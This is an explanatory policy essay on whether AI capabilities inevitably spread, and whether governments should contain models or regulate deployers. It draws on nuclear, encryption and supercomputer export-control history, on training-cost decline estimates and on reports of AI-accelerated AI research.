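# The spread of AI capabilities, and whether to contain models or regulate those who deploy them

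## What is claimed and what the words mean

Governments that want to limit the harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can control the AI systems themselves, by limiting who may build them, keep copies of them or use them. Or they can regulate the people and organisations that put the systems to work, such as a hospital that reads scans with AI or a bank that screens loan applicants with it. Some people think the first approach is bound to fail because AI capabilities will spread widely whatever anyone does to contain them, a claim known as the diffusion thesis. Its supporters often conclude that rules should bind those who use AI.

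If the thesis is right, a government that tries to hold AI back may spend a great deal of money and sacrifice much civil liberty for a short delay. If it is wrong, a government that gives up control early may never get it back, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have already downloaded.

In July 2026 the question became a public fight in the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against such models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign, but it does not want a ban either. It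 would rather keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's performance at its task; SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares them to dials. After training, anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. The weights are stored in a file, and Koonin points out in *Regulating AI Development* (Hoover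 Institution, 2026) that people can copy such a file in seconds and send it across the world without moving anything physical.

Compute is the usual word for computing resources, meaning chips and the operations they carry out. Developers need an enormous amount of it to train a leading model, and users need some every time they run one. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some downloadable models require specialised hardware to run, while others fit on a personal device.

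A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish this from performance, which is measured directly, for example by how well a model predicts the next word. Although performance tends to rise smoothly, a capability may appear abruptly, so developers can find it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached by a given date.

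Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. (The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source".) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a partner's, which gives the developer some continuing control over how it is used. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't screen their requests in this way or revoke the copy.

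### Four things that people call diffusion

People who argue about whether AI "diffuses" often mean different things by the word. One is the spread of training ability, in which more organisations become able to build a model with a given capability from scratch. Pilz and colleagues' theory is mainly about this. A small company that cannot train a certain model one year may be able to afford it a few years later.

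Possession, by contrast, means holding a model's weights, which does not require knowing how to train one. Meta paid to train Llama 2 and then published the weights in July 2023, so people who could never have paid for the training could get the finished model. Pilz and colleagues add theft as another way to obtain weights.

Access means using the capability through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software sends requests to the model). Users hold no part of the model, and the developer can charge them, watch for misuse or cut them off.

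The last is adoption, meaning that people and organisations work out how to use AI well and change their routines accordingly. This can take a firm years, even if a tool becomes available to everyone overnight. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense when it calls for AI that "diffuses into every sector". The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also use "diffusion" this way, and they think it is slow. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

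Whether an AI capability has spread depends on whether "spread" means access, possession, the ability to train an equal model, or adoption. For example, everyone can use the models behind ChatGPT and Claude through a website, but nobody can download them. Access has therefore spread to anyone with a browser, while possession hasn't spread at all. A public website also does not by itself give anyone the money or skill to train an equal model, and adoption will differ from one office to the next.

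The answer also matters in practice, because access can be withdrawn. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic took two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a US government directive barred "any foreign national" from using them. No directive could have done the same to copies that other people had downloaded. A downloaded copy still needs hardware to run, though. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open weights are usable by anyone "with access to the needed computing power", which excludes a person who has the file but neither owns nor can rent the chips.

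From here on, "diffusion" means the spread of a given capability to more people and organisations, whether they train a model, hold a copy or only use one. "Adoption" is a separate term because the two can differ greatly in the cases that worry governments most. Kapoor and Narayanan observe in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for the slow process of organisational adoption.

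### Containment, developers and deployers

Containment means limiting who can build, hold or use a capable model. Examples include export controls on chips, licences for training or distributing models, bans on publishing weights, and gated access, where a developer offers a model only to approved users. Many writers call this approach nonproliferation, a word borrowed from nuclear weapons policy.

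The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses it in their own activities. Laws draw the boundary in more detail. If a hospital buys access to a model and uses it to sort patients by urgency, the organisation that trained the model is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that uses its own model to screen job applicants is both. A fraudster running a downloaded model on a laptop is also a deployer, though less likely than the hospital to cooperate with regulators.

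Deployment-side regulation means rules on deployers and how they use AI. A simple example would be a rule that a bank must be able to explain why it refused a loan. The rule would apply whichever model the bank used, and even if it used none.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm from AI into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. In one of its examples, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files, then sells the files to a foreign state. Containment would try to keep the model from being built or from reaching the criminal. A law against the fraud would act at the point of use, by threatening punishment. The company can also train its staff to spot such emails, or make sure that no employee can open the files alone. These last measures make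 the attack less likely to work without restricting the model or regulating its user, and several authors would put most of the effort into them.

Some proposals do not fit neatly into either containment or rules on use. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. Its reason is that rules about particular models or uses may miss the main risks of frontier development. Requiring a developer to report its safety tests, for example, would not restrict who may hold or use the model.

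### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

Whether containment can work depends partly on its aim. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of aim in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability. Her example is a model good enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Such a model will be as dangerous in five years as it is today, whether or not better models exist. Anyone who wants to prevent the danger has to keep every model that can do this away from every would-be attacker, even as the cost of reaching that level of ability falls.

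A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government might want to reduce the number of organisations that can build world-class computing clusters, which may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. These clusters get larger and more expensive as the frontier moves, so there are few to monitor. Toner thinks export controls on chips could plausibly serve this aim but would be useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

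Toner explains the trouble with fixed targets by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Her argument is about misuse by people, and she explicitly excludes frontier targets and the risk that AI systems escape human control.

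### The argument in five premises

Different authors supply different parts of the case for moving from models to deployers. Put together, it runs:

1. The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls over time.
2. Sooner or later, some holder of the capability will release it, lose it or be matched by someone else.
3. No acceptable control prevents this for long.
4. Rules on models work only while few organisations hold capable ones.
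5. Rules on deployers still work after the capability has spread.

Therefore governments should move their effort from models to deployers.

The first premise is that training a model to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to cheaper chips and to better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same performance. The best models could still get more expensive every year.

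Premise 2 concerns the ways a capability gets out. A developer may publish its weights, a thief may take them, or a rival may train something as good. The premise is stronger when more organisations hold the capability, because any one of them could let it out. Suppose, for illustration, that ten organisations hold it and each has a one in ten chance of letting it out in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that none of them lets it out that year is 0.9^10, or about 35%. R Street, a free-market think tank, raises the same issue in *Model Panic* when it asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already believe that governments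 can no longer limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to benign users.

Premise 3 has a factual part and a moral part. On the facts, Koonin argues that inspectors have little to inspect, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one doing something harmless. He also expects countries to break agreements that weaken them militarily or economically, and voters to resist giving up the medical and other benefits of AI. The moral part is what counts as "acceptable". Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about keeping capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even API access, and tighten those restrictions as the technology advances. Someone who feared a catastrophe enough might accept controls that Kapoor and Narayanan reject. "For long" could also mean months or a decade, which matters a lot to anyone hoping to use the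 time to prepare.

Premise 4 rests on the number of actors a rule would cover. Bernardi and colleagues reason that if a rule applies to every model above an absolute level of capability, falling costs will bring more and more small actors under it, perhaps one day individual citizens. They consider that prospect impractical and undesirable. They allow that rules tied to relative performance, in effect to the frontier, may remain more feasible, so Toner's distinction matters here too.

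The fifth premise assumes that the law can still govern what people do with a technology when it can't control the technology itself. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, argues that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but lawmakers don't set up a separate regime for how hammers are made. Koonin also considers rules on domestic use workable and already under way, in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. However, "work" can mean two things in this premise. A hospital can comply before anyone gets hurt, while with a criminal the law mostly has to rely on the threat of punishment and on catching the offender afterwards.

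An earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), similarly favors rules on use, but for a different reason. It warns that attempts to make the models themselves safe could create an imbalance of power so severe that it destroys society. A reader could accept this argument without believing that the spread of AI is inevitable.

Conversely, a person can expect AI to spread widely and still want containment, by rejecting premise 3 or by doubting that rules on deployers would be enough. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, expects AI to spread as the printing press and the engine did. Yet *Containment for AI* (Suleyman 2024) calls containment "the only answer". Part of the disagreement is over the word, since he uses it to cover regulation, technical safety work and new forms of ownership and accountability, which go far beyond limits on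 who can build, hold or use a model. But he does want licensing, and he wants societies to remain able, in the extreme case, to say no. He treats rapid spread as the default and as the reason to resist it.

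## Whether history shows that technologies always spread

Suleyman argues, mostly from history, that AI will inevitably spread. He thinks there is a "seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads everywhere. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold just 69 cars in the eight years after he invented his automobile in 1885, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships.

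Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. He calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" because countries still deploy thousands of warheads, new states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. This answer is weaker than it looks, because his law was about spread. Large arsenals and near misses show that nuclear weapons are dangerous in the hands of the countries that have them, but not that many more countries have got them.

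### What the examples can prove

A bigger problem is selection bias in the examples. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe. But people only call a technology general-purpose once it has found uses all over the economy, so the list could hardly include one that failed to spread, which makes it poor evidence that technologies always do.

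In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas examines weapons that states abandoned or never built, which get less attention than the weapons arms control failed to stop. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb was never carried out. Maas adds that when a state drops such a weapon, people often assume later that it would never have worked.

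A more modest version of Suleyman's law is still defensible, which is that a technology that is useful to nearly everyone and keeps getting cheaper will eventually spread. AI probably fits that description. But this version is close to a truism, and "eventually" could mean two years or fifty. A government also can't infer from it whether everything the technology can do will spread together. Civilian nuclear technology spread to many countries after the Second World War, partly because the United States gave it away, but most of those countries still don't have nuclear weapons.

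### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither is easy to get. Natural uranium contains only a little of the isotope that bombs require, so a country has to concentrate it in an enrichment plant. According to *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Few countries could supply that much power, and its use would have been hard to hide.

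Even so, most experts expected the bomb to spread. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts the history in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A secret study the month before had named eight candidates and suggested that the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. After India tested a device in 1974, the CIA listed ten countries that might go nuclear. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built weapons. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, and nine countries have the bomb today.

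Bomb fuel has become much easier to make, so its scarcity probably doesn't explain why nuclear weapons haven't spread further. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates isotopes, whose basic design dates from the 1960s. According to Milan's account of Kemp's findings, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could use that design to build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run off a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal resources, and that he believes access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

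Since then, weak demand has been the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud argues that the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb. The superpowers protected allies that did not build one. Exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made a secret programme risky. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 signatories, helped countries reassure their neighbours, who then had less reason to build bombs.

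The need for scarce fissile material slowed nuclear weapons programmes and gave inspectors something to look for. But a slow, expensive route mainly deters governments that are not fully committed to getting a bomb. Pakistan, whose leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto talked of eating "grass or leaves" to get one, eventually succeeded.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s the US government treated most encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only encryption with 40-bit keys, because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

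The US government also restricted the export of encryption software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an easy-to-use encryption program, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years, as Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* recounts. By 1997 a company was selling PGP. *The History of Code is Free Speech*, by Gene Hoffman (2020), one of the company's executives, describes how it got around the export rules. The company printed the complete source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners, because its lawyers thought the government could not ban the export of a book.

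Foreign companies didn't need the book to make encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms. Some of the growth may reflect a more thorough search, and a group called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the work. Still, foreign buyers clearly had plenty of choice. The German company Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and it ended up with half the European market.

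The government first proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, in 1993. It would give the public strong encryption while federal agencies kept a copy of every key. Only two of 320 public comments supported the idea, according to New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way for users to block the government's access. Officials then offered to relax export controls for companies that deposited their keys with approved third parties, but this was also unpopular. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government backed down in 1998 and allowed exports of 56-bit products without any promise to make the keys recoverable. From January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers outside seven countries, after a technical review.

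These controls failed because encryption software was easy to copy and the number of suppliers kept growing, but they did have some effect. A 1996 government study that Hoffman and colleagues cite found that American companies still dominated the software market and that the controls may have discouraged them from improving security. As late as 2001, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that the controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. So the rules probably left many ordinary users with weaker protection, while careful criminals could still get PGP.

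### High-performance computers

Powerful computers are physical objects, so they should be easier to control than software. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American companies made almost all of them, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales, partly because such machines can help a country design better nuclear weapons. The US rules required a licence to export any machine above a certain speed, which officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Then they had to keep raising the limit:

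| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military use, 7,000 for any use | China, Russia, India and others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

That is almost a thousandfold increase in ten years, or about a doubling every year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. A new Intel chip reportedly prompted the 2002 change, and the new limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 processors.

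Buyers could also link weaker machines together. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the system as "ineffective" in *Export Controls* (December 2000). The limit was 28,000 MTOPS at the time, and people had already built clusters of uncontrolled computers that reached about 70,000. A research centre in India, one of the countries under the stricter rules, had a cluster. But clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand, so the controls still made computing harder for their targets.

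Whether the controls failed depends on their aim. They could not keep a set level of computing power out of foreign hands for long, because mass production kept making that level cheaper. Doing so might not have helped much anyway, since the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Keeping rivals some distance behind the best machines was more realistic. These two aims match Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets. A government with the second aim would expect to raise the limit regularly, but the auditors found that officials raised the limits according to what was already on sale, without working out what a foreign military could do at each speed.

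An older system may have done better. From 1949 to 1994, Western countries jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the woeful state of the bloc's technology when it collapsed as evidence that the restrictions had an effect, though central planning was surely partly to blame.

### Technologies that people left alone

In the encryption and computer cases, many people wanted the technology and governments tried to stop them. Sometimes the people who could build a technology choose not to. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of examples from the research group AI Impacts, includes geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and dates the restraint from either 1974 or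 2006. Weak demand among potential users decided this case, since no treaty or shortage fully explains the restraint. The estimate overstates any one country's incentive, because the benefits would be spread across the world. A country may still go ahead with geoengineering.

Long delays can also have odd causes. Maas says that investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He also mentions Japan's 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. His example of early electric cars is less convincing. He attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

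Maas thinks these cases give little reason for hope about restraining AI. Restraint was easier when a project was many years of work away from any profitable use, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions to be weak or absent for AI.

### What AI shares with these cases

AI chips have the most in common with bomb fuel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control chips because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold a physical object, chips are easy to count, and few companies make them. Each item on the nuclear exporters' list of sensitive goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Chips don't give off radiation, though, so border guards will find them harder to detect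 than uranium.

Chips also become harder to control over time, as the old supercomputers did, because a given amount of computing power gets cheaper every year. Sastry and colleagues expect this to gradually weaken many controls on computing and want regulators to review their thresholds at least annually. Falling prices also put pressure on the present export controls on AI chips.

Weights are more like encryption software, because copying them costs almost nothing. But one programmer could write PGP, while only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model. A government therefore has only a few places to watch until somebody publishes or steals the weights. After that, the comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, someone with bomb designs still has to obtain the material, whereas someone with published weights can use the model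 without paying to train it.

The basic designs for nuclear bombs spread quite early, but knowing a design was not enough to build a bomb. AI training methods are similarly useless without computing power. However, better methods reduce how much computing power a developer needs, so controlling chips becomes less effective as those methods spread.

AI seems to differ most from nuclear weapons in the demand for it. Very few people want help making smallpox, but millions want help with programming or biology, and a single model may be able to provide both. A country that did without AI would also lose a great deal of ordinary commerce and science, while most countries lose little by not having a bomb.

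### If bombs needed less uranium every year

Toner imagines a world in which a bomb takes less and less uranium and enrichment, and this describes the problem of fixed-capability targets well. She says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The centrifuge made part of Toner's scenario real. It greatly reduced the effort of enriching uranium, though a bomb still needed about as much of it. Even so, the number of nuclear states barely rose.

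That is only partly reassuring. Governments are few and easy to identify, and other governments can protect, bribe or threaten them. But Toner is worried about terrorists and hackers, and nobody can offer them a security guarantee.

Toner's comparison understates how quickly AI can spread. Each bomb-maker in her world still has to find some uranium, so the weapons spread one maker at a time, whereas an AI developer can publish a model and, the same day, supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. But the comparison also makes defence look harder than it is. A small bomb is no defence against other small bombs, while defenders can use a stronger AI model to find and fix the flaws that a weaker one would exploit. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, and she leaves frontier targets out of the comparison.

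Her story doesn't specify how fast the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls, and the value of inspection depends heavily on that rate. If the amount halved every thirty years, inspecting the big plants could work for generations. If it halved every year, bomb-makers would need less than a thousandth of the original amount after ten years.

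## Why capabilities get cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

The cost of training an AI model with a given ability, the counterpart of Toner's shrinking lump of uranium, has fallen very fast. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues collected these figures and built a simple model of why the cost falls. It implies that almost everyone eventually gets any given capability, but that the richest developers can still stay ahead.

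### Two effects of the same improvement

Suppose a developer invests i dollars in computation for training. Chips turn the money into some number of operations, f_h(i), where h stands for hardware. Training methods then turn the operations into performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, and f_a describes how well they do it (a is for algorithms). So performance is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

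Every year chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of each operation. A developer who spends the same amount next year will therefore get better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer who only wants this year's performance can get it next year for less money, which they call the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects describe the same shift of the curve, which can be seen as a move upwards or to the left. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes better software in the same two ways.

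Three developers with budgets of $500 million, $50 million and $5 million might each want a model that can find serious flaws in a large program. At first none of them can train one. Then chips and methods improve until $500 million is just enough, and only the big developer has the capability. Later the mid-sized developer can train such a model too, and finally the small one. By then $500 million buys a much better model, which can probably do things that the other two developers' models can't. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually be the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

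This simple version wrongly assumes that budgets never change, that everyone has the same chips and methods, and that nobody uses a model someone else trained. A published model helps followers a great deal because they avoid the whole cost of training it. But leaders have raised their budgets faster than anyone else, and they keep many of their methods secret.

Followers also catch up when there is little room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the budget can hardly do better. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The ceiling can be a practical one, as when a cheap language model already catches most of the harmful phrases a content filter needs to catch. Ceilings matter a lot when a danger depends on a fixed level of capability. If a model can already give a novice all the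 information needed to make a pathogen, a better model adds little to that danger, and a company doesn't protect anybody just by having a better one.

### From $500 million to $5 million

The small developer has to wait until the cost of the flaw-finding model falls by a factor of 100. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is ln(100) / ln(r) years.

The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take about 13 years, or 6.6 doublings, to cut the cost of a computation a hundredfold.

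Training methods improve much faster than chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so each year developers need a sixth as much computation to reach the same capability. At that rate, the small developer waits about 2.6 years. The two kinds of progress multiply, so together they cut the cost by a factor of 6 × 1.41, or about 8.5, each year. This shortens the small developer's wait by only five months, to about 2.2 years, and the mid-sized developer waits about 1.1 years.

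The sixfold figure rests on a way of comparing models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Putting models from different years on one scale let the researchers estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given ability shrinks. They acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. Some Claude models did better at coding than their number predicted and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

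Other estimates differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a bit less than twice as efficient each year. But the biggest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and some methods hardly help at that size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments therefore probably miss a good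 part of the progress. For the same reason, small developers may get less out of a new method than the company that invented it.

At the other extreme, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that efficiency may rise 60-fold a year for those catching up. A commenter objected that the result relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of computation. Matching an inefficient model with less computation is easier than doing the same for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the commenter wanted separate estimates for the two cases.

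| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in training cost, with cheaper chips | Years from $500 million to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 13.3 |
| 1.9-fold | 2.7-fold | 4.7 |
| 6-fold | 8.5-fold | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 85-fold | 1.0 |

So the first premise of the diffusion thesis looks sound, but the wait could plausibly be one year or five, a big difference for a government that wants to prepare. These sums cover only the computation for the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments, and they hold only if the small developer knows the methods.

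### The cost of using a model

The cost of running a model is also falling, apparently faster than the cost of training one. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 5- to 10-fold. The rate depends heavily on the task. Erol and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

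These figures matter to people who already have access to a model or hold a copy of one, but they don't show who can train one. At 13-fold a year, a hacker who can afford ten attempts at a target today could afford about 130 equally good ones a year from now, if he has access to the newer, more efficient models.

The people with the most chips also benefit. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) explains that many models do better when they use more computation on a task, and that some now keep improving well past the largest amount they used on any task in training. Someone running a model in a data centre may therefore get results that someone running the same weights on a laptop never will.

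### Why a lead can last

The simplest reason the leaders stay ahead is money. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times as much as GPT-3. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Unless the two companies are paying much more for the same computation, they are probably taking a growing share of the world's supply.

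A company with that many chips can also run more copies of a model and run them faster. Our small developer may eventually train a model that finds flaws in software, but it might only have enough chips to search a few programs at a time, while a leader with an equally good model could search thousands.

Secrecy also helps the leaders stay ahead. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that leading developers' new methods now reach others only through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Companies are wary even of publishing measurements. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some in November 2026, he wrote that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

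Leaders also have better models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article by 机器之心, gives scores for three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using the method of Ho and colleagues. The November model scored 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration. Comparing followers with the best public model therefore underestimates how far they are behind the best unreleased ones.

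Still, several companies share the lead. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others, were only about four months apart, and any of them could let a capability spread.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader might also pull further ahead by using its best models to invent the next ones. Pilz and colleagues mentioned this in 2023 as something that sufficiently capable models might allow, and by mid-2026 it was under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

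Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

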